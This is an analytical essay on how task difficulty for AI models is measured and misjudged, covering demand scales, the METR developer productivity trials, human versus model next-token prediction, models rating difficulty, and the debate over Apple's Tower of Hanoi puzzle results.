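Knowing the level of reasoning each task demands resolves much of the dispute. A model can be excellent at level 1 reasoning and poor at level 4, so the same model can score near-perfectly on GSM8K and low on OlymMATH Hard. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fell from 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH to 13.3% on the hard half. The reasoning level the problems typically required rose only from about 3 to 4, but the model's success rate fell most sharply between those levels.

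GPQA shows that a benchmark can measure something other than what people use it to measure. Its science questions were meant to be ones that a web search wouldn't answer, and the ratings confirm that they mainly demand knowledge. Researchers and developers nevertheless cite GPQA scores as evidence of reasoning. The Diamond subset is harder than the full set because it demands more knowledge, and its reasoning levels are, if anything, slightly lower.

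In RIMO, the hidden demand lowers the models' scores. One version of the benchmark asks for a number and the other for a proof. Models did worse on the proofs, which the RIMO paper attributes to weak mathematical reasoning. But the ratings for reasoning barely differ between the versions, while those for verbal expression and comprehension are considerably higher for the proofs. The proofs also had a stricter grading method, which stopped at the first flawed step.

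Many of the benchmarks also cover too narrow a range of difficulty. Within each of SVAMP, GSM8K and USAMO 2025, nearly all the questions are within a level or two of one another on the reasoning scales. If a model passes every question at level 1, its ability could be level 2 or level 5. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn against using such scores to predict how well a model will reason on easier or harder problems, even when the benchmark does test reasoning.

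These findings support the premise that evaluators overlook demands, but not the conclusion that this mostly makes models look weak. When evaluators overlook the writing involved in a proof, they understate the task's difficulty and blame the model's reasoning when it fails. When they treat GSM8K as a test of advanced reasoning, they overstate how much reasoning it needs and overrate the model. GPQA can cause either error, because knowledge decides whether a model passes, but the result looks like evidence of how well it reasons.

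Zhou and colleagues examined 12 sets of questions, counting separate versions of a benchmark. People had used seven of them to argue that models can reason and five to argue that they can't. The seven all require low or middling levels of reasoning, while the five mostly require high levels. In this sample, overlooked features made the models look better at least as often as they made them look worse. But the researchers chose well-known benchmarks at the center of a dispute, so we can't infer from the count how common each error is across all evaluations.

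### Demands that the scales leave out

The scales cover only the demands that someone thought to include. Zhou and colleagues based them on research into human abilities, animal cognition and AI, and wanted them to be understandable to people. None of the 18 covers recovering a word's spelling from its tokens. Counting the letters in "strawberry" would score 0 or 1 on nearly every scale, however badly a model does at it.

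If the missing demand affects every question, the whole success curve drops and the model's abilities are underestimated. Something like this happened with Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, two early models that were not trained to follow instructions. They often repeated a question instead of answering it, so their success rates were low even at the lowest levels. If the missing demand affects only some questions, the model will fail unexpectedly on questions with low ratings, and an evaluator can investigate why.

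One such failure may be due to a wrong answer key rather than to the model. GPT-4o failed a question about which position the Estonian politician Siim Kallas held after he was foreign minister, though both GPT-4o and the human raters had rated the question's highest demand at 3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that other demands close to the model's ability may explain failures like this. But the answer key gives a post that Kallas took up in 2004, and he had been prime minister between the two posts.

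Zhou and colleagues' main answer to the problem of missing demands is that more scales can be added, and they plan to add some for models that handle images or control robots. Atypicality and volume already cover part of the gap. Atypicality, for instance, accounts for an unfamiliar question being harder for a model that has memorized many familiar ones. The researchers concede that two nearly identical phrasings of a question, which would normally get the same ratings, can lead a model to different answers.

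Later users have not always kept the extraneous scales. *Scales++* (2025), which uses GPT-4o's ratings to choose small subsets of benchmark questions, lists only the 16 scales for abilities and knowledge. Leaving out the extraneous scales does little harm to prediction, since the average AUC on new benchmarks fell only from 0.75 to 0.73 without atypicality, volume and unguessability. But those three features alone gave an AUC of 0.74 on familiar tasks, so a question's familiarity, length and guessability predict fairly well whether a model will get it right. An evaluator who drops these features loses the ratings most likely to show that a test is measuring something other than the ability it is named for.

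## How well people and models guess difficulty

Most difficulty labels start as a guess. A teacher marks an exercise as easy, an annotator picks a time band for a programming task, or a researcher estimates how long an experiment should take. Guessing takes little effort, and for very long tasks evaluators often have no other estimate. But guesses can put tasks in the wrong order. They can also be consistently too low or too high, which the correlation between guessed and actual difficulty doesn't show.

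### Teachers and thesis writers

People who know a subject well often misjudge what beginners find hard, which education researchers call the expert blind spot. *Expert Blind Spot Among Preservice Teachers* (Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino, 2003) asked 48 future teachers how difficult school students would find various algebra problems. Those with more advanced training in mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems. But *The Real Story Behind Story Problems* (Kenneth Koedinger and Mitchell Nathan, 2004) reported that high school students solved roughly two thirds of the story problems they were given and only a little over 40% of the matching equations.

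Suppose a waiter works 6 hours, gets $30 in tips and goes home with $90. A student who is weak at algebra can still find the hourly wage by subtracting the tips and dividing by 6. The equation 6x + 30 = 90 poses the same problem but also requires the student to read algebraic notation, and people who have used that notation for years no longer notice this requirement. The teachers got the order of difficulty partly wrong because they underestimated how hard equations are and overestimated how hard story problems are, so expertise doesn't simply make everything look easy.

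Guesses about working time err more consistently. People tend to expect their own projects to finish sooner than they do, which is called the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Their average estimate assuming everything went as badly as possible was 49 days, which was still too short.

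The same researchers found that people did not underestimate how long *others* would take. Benchmark annotators also estimate the time that somebody else would need, so the planning fallacy is probably not why the annotators of SWE-bench Verified guessed too low.

### Developers and their AI tools

A person can also misjudge how much easier a tool makes a task. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this for METR with 16 developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it.

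| Source | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers expected a task that takes 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it, but it took 119. Doing the tasks hardly changed their estimate. The measured slowdown is based on working times the developers reported themselves, so their general impression contradicted their own records.

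The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the true effect could be close to zero but is very unlikely to be a saving of 20%. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust takeaway than "AI slows down developers".

The experts' forecasts may have been so optimistic because earlier experiments had mostly used simpler work. In one, developers with AI were 56% faster at writing a basic web server, a task that resembles a lot of text in models' training data. Someone who applied that result to mature projects with about a million lines of code would underestimate how difficult the work was for the tools of early 2025, and so overrate them.

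The estimated size of the effect is out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) calls these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which removed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

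One developer reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. That may well be true, but the first trial gave us reason to distrust such estimates. The second experiment doesn't undermine the first one's finding about people's judgment, since better tools don't by themselves make people better at judging how much time they save.

### Whether people can tell which tasks a model will fail

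The developers were wrong about the average effect of AI, but an evaluator may still be able to tell which tasks will be difficult for a model.

In 2024, Zhou, Moros-Daval and several other researchers who later built the 18 demand scales published *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* in *Nature*. They compared people's expectations of difficulty with the results of models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The models failed more often on tasks that people expected to be hard, but people could not rely on the answers without checking them at any level of difficulty. Making the models larger and training them to follow instructions had improved their results on hard tasks without eliminating their errors on easy ones.

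Those models are now several generations old, but later tests have found both parts of the pattern. *SciPredict* (2026) had models and human experts predict the outcomes of natural science experiments. The models were more accurate on the questions the experts had rated less difficult, so the ratings were informative about both models and people.

Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on puzzles that involve finding words whose letters meet given constraints. People found "loll" 83.4% of the time, while the models missed it 98.3% of the time. The models also missed "data", "toon" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although these words are clearly in their vocabulary. Rating the words by how easily people find them would greatly underestimate their difficulty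 for the models.

These words were chosen because they are striking, so they don't show how common such failures are. The paper also reports that models agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any single model agreed with people, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between models. The two figures use slightly different units (whole puzzles and single words), but they suggest that models share some difficulties that people don't have, which a person guessing from experience would consistently miss.

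The Dutch puzzles that GPT-5.6 Sol solved and people didn't are surprises of the opposite kind. *The Shared Word* reports that manual inspection of the 43 items found no single cause, though the model seemed better at generating and testing candidate answers. People's expectations are a reasonable guide to the order of difficulty, but they can overestimate or underestimate it, and people often can't explain why even after seeing the results.

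### Predicting the next word

It is hard to judge how difficult language models' first training task is. The model receives a piece of text and predicts the next token, and software then adjusts the model to make the true token more likely. People who doubt that models can think often describe them as "just" predicting the next word, which makes the task sound easy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2023 that predicting human text is harder than being a human. He was answering the claim that a model trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. He reasoned that a text can be harder to predict than to write. A writer can multiply the primes 89 and 97 and write "8,633 = 89 × 97", but someone who has read only "8,633 =" must factor the number to know what comes next. A person can spend an hour composing a rap battle that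 a predictor has to anticipate word by word. A scientist can run an experiment and write down the result, which a predictor has to work out from the description of the method. Training therefore continues to reward a model for improving after it has matched the writers.

One reply is that brains learn by prediction too. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. Knowledge improves these predictions, as when someone who meets a tiger knows that tigers pounce. The essay uses the theory to argue that being trained on prediction doesn't stop a system from thinking, but critics of Yudkowsky use it to attack his comparison. They argue that predicting all sensory input would require understanding almost the whole observable world, and so would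 predicting all text, so neither task is harder unless there is a limit on how well it has to be done.

Even with a limit set, there's no neutral sense in which a person's prediction task is harder than GPT-4's or the reverse, because each would fail at the other's task. People predict what they see and hear well enough to live as people, but they would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 would fail at a person's task.

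Yudkowsky replied that he agreed the general comparison would be false and had not meant to make it. He meant only that training on human text keeps rewarding a model for improving past the human level. That narrower argument is correct and refutes the claim he was answering. It doesn't show how good models will become, since training would also reward a model for factoring 600-digit numbers instantly, and nobody expects one to learn that.

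Researchers can compare how well people and models predict ordinary text. Before anyone had done so carefully, a widely cited 2020 presentation put people well ahead, with a perplexity of about 12 compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Perplexity measures how uncertain a predictor is, so lower is better. A predictor with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The estimate for people came from extrapolating a curve far beyond its data.

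*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments that measured how well people predict the next token, rather than relying on guesses about it. In the first, 60 people read random passages of web text and guessed each next token, and the website showed them the right one after every guess. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model more than a thousand times smaller, beat every participant. Practice helped little. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

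This experiment counts only the top guess, whereas training also rewards a model for giving the right token a high probability when it isn't the favorite. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. The second experiment therefore showed them the start of a text and two candidates, the true next token and one generated by GPT-2 small, and asked how likely each was to be the true one. Such comparisons are enough to recover a probability. If r(x) is how likely a person considers token x relative to the true token, then the person's probability for the true token is:

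h = 1 / Σ r(x)

The sum runs over all tokens, including the true one, for which r is 1. Suppose the true token is "mat", and a person considers "rug" half as likely, "floor" a quarter as likely and everything else impossible. The sum is 1.75, so the person gives "mat" a probability of 57%. Since nobody can make 50,000 comparisons, the researchers used only about ten alternatives per text and gave more weight to those that GPT-2 small rarely generates.

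Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons and again did worse than small models. But this method puts people at a greater disadvantage than the first. They could choose only from 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%, some found the scoring rule confusing, and overconfidence raises perplexity a lot. The results therefore partly reflect how bad people are at stating probabilities. Sampling only ten alternatives also caused an error in people's favor, because such a sample tends to miss rare tokens and makes any predictor's perplexity look too low.

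One problem with the first experiment is that people don't normally read in tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the text, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. Tokens put people at a disadvantage here, the reverse of the "strawberry" problem. The researchers could not tell how much of the change came from tokens, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do. An earlier version of the study, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, claimed that people did worse than even a toy model with two layers. The published paper compares them mainly with models of around a billion parameters.

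Five hours is also very little practice. A champion Go player has trained for years and is the best of many who tried, and nobody has put that much effort into guessing tokens. The experiments show that ordinary people are worse at this than small models, but not how good a person could become.

Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the models' advantage to memory. An English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. A model is therefore much more likely than a person to know that "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" continues with "Tupelo". It can also recall exactly a word that appeared thousands of words earlier, which a reader would have forgotten.

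Oh and Linzen's main evidence comes from how long people take to read each word. As models became better at prediction, their probabilities at first matched people's reading times more closely. Since around 2022, the best predictors have matched people less well because they assign high probabilities to too many words. For example, people stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, but models' probabilities predict only mild difficulty. Measuring how hard each word is for people to predict would therefore overstate the difficulty for current models, and would overstate it more as models improve.

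GPT-2 predicted the next token better than the people tested, but that doesn't make it a better writer than they are. A writer needs only one good way to continue a text, but predicting the next token well requires the right probabilities for all the ways other writers might have continued, including their odd spellings and favorite phrases. Someone who judged GPT-2's next-token prediction by its writing would conclude that people must be better at prediction, which is why the results surprised some researchers.

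### Models as judges of difficulty

Evaluators increasingly use models rather than people to rate how hard a task is. GPT-4o's demand ratings relied on detailed rubrics, and models rate difficulty less reliably without such rubrics.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tested whether Claude can estimate how long work takes people. It used 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects that had recorded both the developers' advance estimates and the time actually spent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only each task's title and description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers, who knew the code. The gap was wider when the correlation was calculated on the logarithms of the times, which reflects the size of the errors as well as the order, with 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers.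 Adding ten worked examples to the prompt raised Claude's log correlation slightly, to 0.48, but lowered its rank correlation to 0.39.

Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Even a good guesser with little information would do this to some extent. If a title doesn't reveal whether a task takes one hour or ten, the best guess is somewhere in between, which is too high for the short task and too low for the long one. With a correlation of 0.46, the guesses that minimize error would vary less than half as much as the true times.

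If an evaluator uses compressed estimates as the lengths of test tasks, weaker models will look too strong, stronger models will look too weak, and progress will look too slow. For example, Claude might estimate 40 minutes for tasks that take 20 minutes, and 3 hours for tasks that take 9 hours. A model whose horizon moves from the shorter tasks to the longer ones has improved by a factor of 27, or 4.8 doublings. By Claude's estimates the factor would be only 4.5, or 2.2 doublings, so progress would look less than half as fast as it was.

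Claude's estimates were also very consistent when the researchers reworded the request, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between the new estimates and the old ones. The estimates correlated much less with actual times, so a user who repeats the question and gets nearly the same answer can't assume it is accurate.

Anthropic used the method on 100,000 conversations and estimated that Claude reduces the time a task takes by about 80%. This figure compares the time the work would take without AI to the time people spent with Claude. The test against developers' records supports only the estimates of time without AI. For the time spent with Claude, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see the work people do outside the conversation, such as checking and correcting the answers. The developers in METR's trial also misjudged how the time their work took with AI compared to the time it would take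 without it.

Models can also misjudge what people find hard. La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues (2026), in *The “Easy Trap”*, had four AI systems, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2, rate the difficulty of 32 arithmetic questions from 1 to 100. They compared the ratings with the answers of 770 undergraduates at an Indonesian university. The systems ranked the questions in roughly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.70 when difficulty was estimated from the students' answers using item response theory. The worst misjudgments were about fractions.

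| Question | Students who got it right | Average rating by the models | Common wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ÷ ½ | 34.2% | 12 | 50, 100 |
| Estimate 12/13 + 7/8 | 38.4% | 13 | 19, 21 |
| 2⅗ + 1⅔ | 42.6% | 17 | 3⅝, 3 8/15 |
| ⅔ − ⅗ | 44.9% | 15 | ½, ⅕ |
| 12/15 ÷ 4/15 | 55.3% | 13 | 3/15, ⅕ |

The correct answer to 100 ÷ ½ is 200, because 100 contains 200 halves. Many students chose 50, which fits the belief that division makes numbers smaller. With four answer options, 34.2% is not far above the 25% that blind guessing would give, yet no system rated the question above 18.

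La Hadi and colleagues suggest that the models rate a question by where it appears in the curriculum. Children learn fractions early and the procedure is short, so the question looks easy, but the rating doesn't account for students' misconceptions. This resembles the expert blind spot, except that Nathan and Petrosino's experts had learned algebra themselves and forgotten what was hard about it.

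The ratings can only show that these five questions were harder for the students than others with similar ratings. A rating of 12 out of 100 doesn't predict that 12% of students will fail, so the gap between a rating of 12 and a failure rate of 66% doesn't measure the models' error. The five questions are also the most extreme of the 32. (The paper's text puts the failure rate of all five above 66.8%, but its table gives 45% to 66%.) Even so, the errors on fraction questions were mostly in the same direction, while those on other questions formed no consistent pattern. A prompt that mentioned common misconceptions might have corrected some of the errors, but the researchers leave that for future work.

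In *SciPredict*, models' ratings of difficulty did not track their own accuracy, although human experts' ratings did. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found something similar with a graduate economics exam. Each model rated every problem from 1 to 10 in a separate conversation, with instructions not to solve it. The models recognized the very hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring to the problems hurt performance most on those the models had rated as easy.

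These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that GPT-4o's single rating of difficulty predicted models' successes fairly well. The range of questions probably explains much of the difference. The questions GPT-4o rated ranged from trivial to olympiad level, while the economics problems all came from one graduate course. It's easier to tell a school exercise from an olympiad problem than to rank two exam questions. Running a model on several similar tasks is therefore a better way to find out which is hardest for it than asking it to judge.

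### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Experts have also overstated how hard tasks would be for AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament that included questions about AI benchmarks. When it checked the forecasts in 2025, it found that models had advanced faster than most participants expected. On four AI benchmarks, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, had given them 9.7%. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters at 2.3%.

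Forecasts on four questions about AI progress over the same few years are not four independent tests, because one wrong assumption about the pace of progress would make them all wrong. A low forecast also doesn't prove that the forecaster misjudged the tasks. If a forecaster expects a score of 40% and the model gets 70%, the one-parameter formula of item response theory puts the gap between the model's ability and the tasks' difficulty 1.25 units higher than expected. The forecaster may have overestimated the tasks' difficulty by 1.25 units, underestimated the future model's ability by 1.25 units, or made some of each mistake.

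METR's scale fixes the difficulty of tasks, so Cotra's forecast of time horizons for 2026 was a forecast of how fast models would improve. It was also too low, which suggests that misjudging the pace of progress can alone produce such errors. If experts instead predicted how an *existing* model would score on a new benchmark, their errors would come mostly from misjudging the difficulty of the new questions, because they could look up the model's results on older benchmarks.

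## Difficulty as number of steps, length and distraction

A task made up of easy steps can still be hard if every step has to be right, because each one is another chance to fail. People often guess that such a task is easy because each of its steps is. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 10 discs need 1,023. A simple rule gives the right move every time, but a solver with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right will finish without an error in only about 36% of attempts (0.999^1,023).

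If the solver is 99.99% accurate per move, it succeeds in 90% of attempts, but at 99% it succeeds in only about one in 29,000. The number of steps a solver completes half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is the accuracy per step. This gives 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that short tests can hide progress, because raising accuracy per step by less than one percentage point can multiply the length of task a model can finish.

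The arithmetic assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that nobody corrects mistakes, but neither has to be true. When the same paper gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so that they only had to carry out the steps, their accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew. This was partly because models made more mistakes when their input already contained some of their own. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before answering reduced it.

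A solver that checks its moves is much more likely to finish a long puzzle. If it works out each move in the Tower of Hanoi three times independently and takes the majority answer, an error rate of 0.1% per move falls to about 3 in a million, and 99.7% of attempts at 10 discs succeed. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the puzzle into single moves and has several model calls vote on each. The system solved 20 discs, which takes over a million moves, without an error. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless we also know whether the solver can catch its mistakes.

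### A constant rate of failure

METR's tasks don't divide into equal moves, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, counted minutes of human working time instead. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. To convert a horizon at success rate q into one at success rate p, we multiply it by ln p / ln q. With p = 80% and q = 50% this ratio is 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours would have an 80% horizon of 77 minutes and a 99% horizon of 3.5 minutes.

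METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take them 15 minutes. The second length is about a quarter of the first, and Ord considered the gap between that ratio and his formula's prediction to be within the noise. His formula assumes a constant rate of failure throughout a task. It has one adjustable number per model where METR's logistic curve has two, and he judged that it fitted about as well. It fitted the results for people less well. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, from which a constant rate predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was more than 20%.

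Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, in which the failure rate can change during a task:

p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for models and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the agent with a 4-hour horizon has an 80% horizon of only 36 minutes. But the data don't favor this curve over METR's, and their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. Ord concluded that nobody knows how long a task models can complete with 99% reliability.

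The new interpretation also has a problem, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. If tasks differ in difficulty, the failure rate can seem to fall with time even though it is constant within every task. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and half have one of 16 hours. The agent passes 73% of 1-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same half-life, it would then pass 8% of 8-hour tasks (0.73^8), but it passes 36%, nearly all of them from the easier half.

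Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's and Hamilton's can't rule out a failure rate that rises within tasks, however precisely they are measured. Running each task twice can test for one. If the failure rate is constant within each task, passing a 2-hour task twice is as hard as passing a 4-hour task of the same kind once, so the share of 2-hour tasks that an agent passes on both runs should equal its success rate on 4-hour tasks. If the share is higher, the failure rate rises during a task.

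In METR's original collection, the rate was higher for all five frontier models, and no model in either collection showed clear evidence of a falling rate. In the enlarged collection, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao warns that the test depends on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data, and that the same pattern would appear if human time were only a loose measure of difficulty. To settle the question, researchers would need to give models the same task at several lengths.

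### Apple's puzzles and the reported collapse

Puzzles are well suited to testing the effect of length because researchers can make them longer without changing the rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a widely discussed paper from Apple, used four puzzles and measured complexity by the number of moves needed for a solution, which it called compositional depth.

| Puzzle | What the solver has to do | Moves needed |
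|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another peg | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)^2 − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Grows roughly in line with n (11 for 3 pairs) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in line with n |

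They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. An attempt failed if it contained a single wrong move.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy collapsed to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around 8 discs. As puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a solution algorithm hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

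### The objections and the replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment mostly written by Claude Opus, replied that the collapse came mainly from the experiment's design.

The most damaging objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people with 6 or more pairs, and scored the models zero for failing to solve these puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the exact conditions. Any number of pairs can cross in a boat for four or more people, but in a smaller boat for k people, at most 2k − 1 pairs can cross, which is 5 pairs for a boat of three. This is the most extreme form of underestimated difficulty, since the evaluators treated impossible puzzles as only slightly longer than solvable ones.

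Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles from a revised version of their paper. They replied that the models mostly failed from 3 pairs onwards, and that the 3-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves. The impossible puzzles therefore can't explain why the failures began at that size.

Lawsen also objected that long solutions might exceed the models' output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs but not 13. An earlier version of the comment assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would have put the limit at 6 or 7 discs, close to the observed collapse. Lawsen corrected this after readers pointed out the mistake. A solution for 8 discs takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't have caused the collapse there.

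The corrected comment argues instead that models choose to stop. One model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues had a good reply, which was that with 8 discs the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and a wrong move is different from stopping early. They also removed all puzzles with more than 12 discs.

However, a model that expects a very long answer may work less carefully from the start, which would explain both the shorter reasoning and the early mistakes. The experiment can't distinguish reduced care from an inability to do better.

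To show that the models understood the puzzle, Lawsen asked several of them for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The models did so with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared the request to letting a student use software in a calculus exam. Lawsen's test shows that the models could produce the method, while the original test shows that they didn't carry it out reliably. Similarly, someone can know how to do long multiplication and still slip when multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand.

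The finding that giving models an algorithm didn't help is weaker than it looks for Checker Jumping. The algorithm in that puzzle's prompt tries possible moves and backtracks when they fail, so the models still had to search for the solution, whereas the Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move.

### Why the number of moves is a poor measure

Lawsen's last objection was that the number of moves measures the work of carrying out a solution rather than the difficulty of finding it. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while Blocks World has many possible moves at each step. The original Blocks World prompt also asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any solution, though the grader accepted any correct solution. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest.

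The Apple results support this objection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 discs, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but it failed River Crossing with 3 pairs, which takes 11 moves, often by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. They say they used the number of moves mainly to compare sizes of the same puzzle, not different puzzles.

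*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* gives an even clearer example that more steps don't always make a puzzle harder. When it tested only solvable versions of River Crossing, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs of actors and agents. That many pairs need a boat that holds at least four people, so two pairs can cross and one pair can return, over and over, with every actor always accompanied by their own agent. With 100 pairs, this routine takes 197 crossings. Three pairs with a boat for two need only 11 crossings, but they can't use such a simple routine.

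Models also fail in different ways on different puzzles, which a count of moves would not show. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained small models on the same four puzzles. In Blocks World, two thirds of one model's failures came from looping and none from illegal moves. In River Crossing, 63% came from illegal moves and none from looping.

Retests found that models still struggle with the Tower of Hanoi. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* let models solve it in stages, and they still failed at around 8 discs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) let a model make one move at a time and see the resulting position, but this did not help it solve puzzles with more discs. Output length is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

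A fixed error rate per move doesn't explain the collapse either. A solver with a constant error rate whose first mistake typically comes at move 50 would complete the 31 moves needed for 5 discs about 65% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed them. Its accuracy per move must have been lower on the larger puzzle. On some attempts it also got through 100 moves with 10 discs but failed before move 50 with 12.

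The Apple study's central observation still holds for the Tower of Hanoi, where the models became less reliable at each step as the puzzle grew, well before they ran out of space. But this doesn't establish a fundamental barrier, because the models date from early 2025 or before, and the MAKER system, which solved 20 discs, shows that checking each step can overcome the problem. The study also had no human baseline. Many people would probably make a mistake if they had to write out 255 moves without a board, so the failure doesn't show that models reason worse than people.

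### Varying difficulty, length and distractors separately

A longer puzzle often has more parts to keep track of as well as more steps. Kaiser and colleagues designed *CogniLoad* (ICLR 2026) to separate the two. Each puzzle introduces several people with attributes such as the color of their socks or the music they last heard. A series of statements then changes the attributes, for example by having everyone in green socks listen to electronic music. At the end, the model has to give one attribute of one person.

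The researchers varied three settings:

- Intrinsic difficulty, from 1 to 10, sets the number of people, attributes and possible values, and how many conditions a statement can contain.
- Length is the number of statements, from 20 to 250.
- The share of relevant statements, from 5% to 95%, determines how many statements change the person in the question. The others are distractors with the same form.

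This gave 140 combinations. Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 reasoning models. They ran most of the open models on 14,000 puzzles each and all the other models on 1,400 each.

Increasing the length lowered scores the most. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 89% at 20 statements to 66% at 50 and 48% at 100. At 250 statements, only GPT-5 (76%) and o3 (68%) still scored above 50%. Their scores also held up best as intrinsic difficulty increased, at 82% and 80% on the highest setting, while 12 of the 22 models scored below 50% on the middle setting.

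The Llama model's results are close to what a constant failure rate would produce. A model that made a fatal mistake on 0.7% of statements would score 87%, 70% and 50% at the three lengths. GPT-5's failure rate per statement instead rose from about 0.04% at 50 statements to 0.11% at 250. These rates are averages over easy and hard puzzles, so they are only a rough test of Ord's idea.

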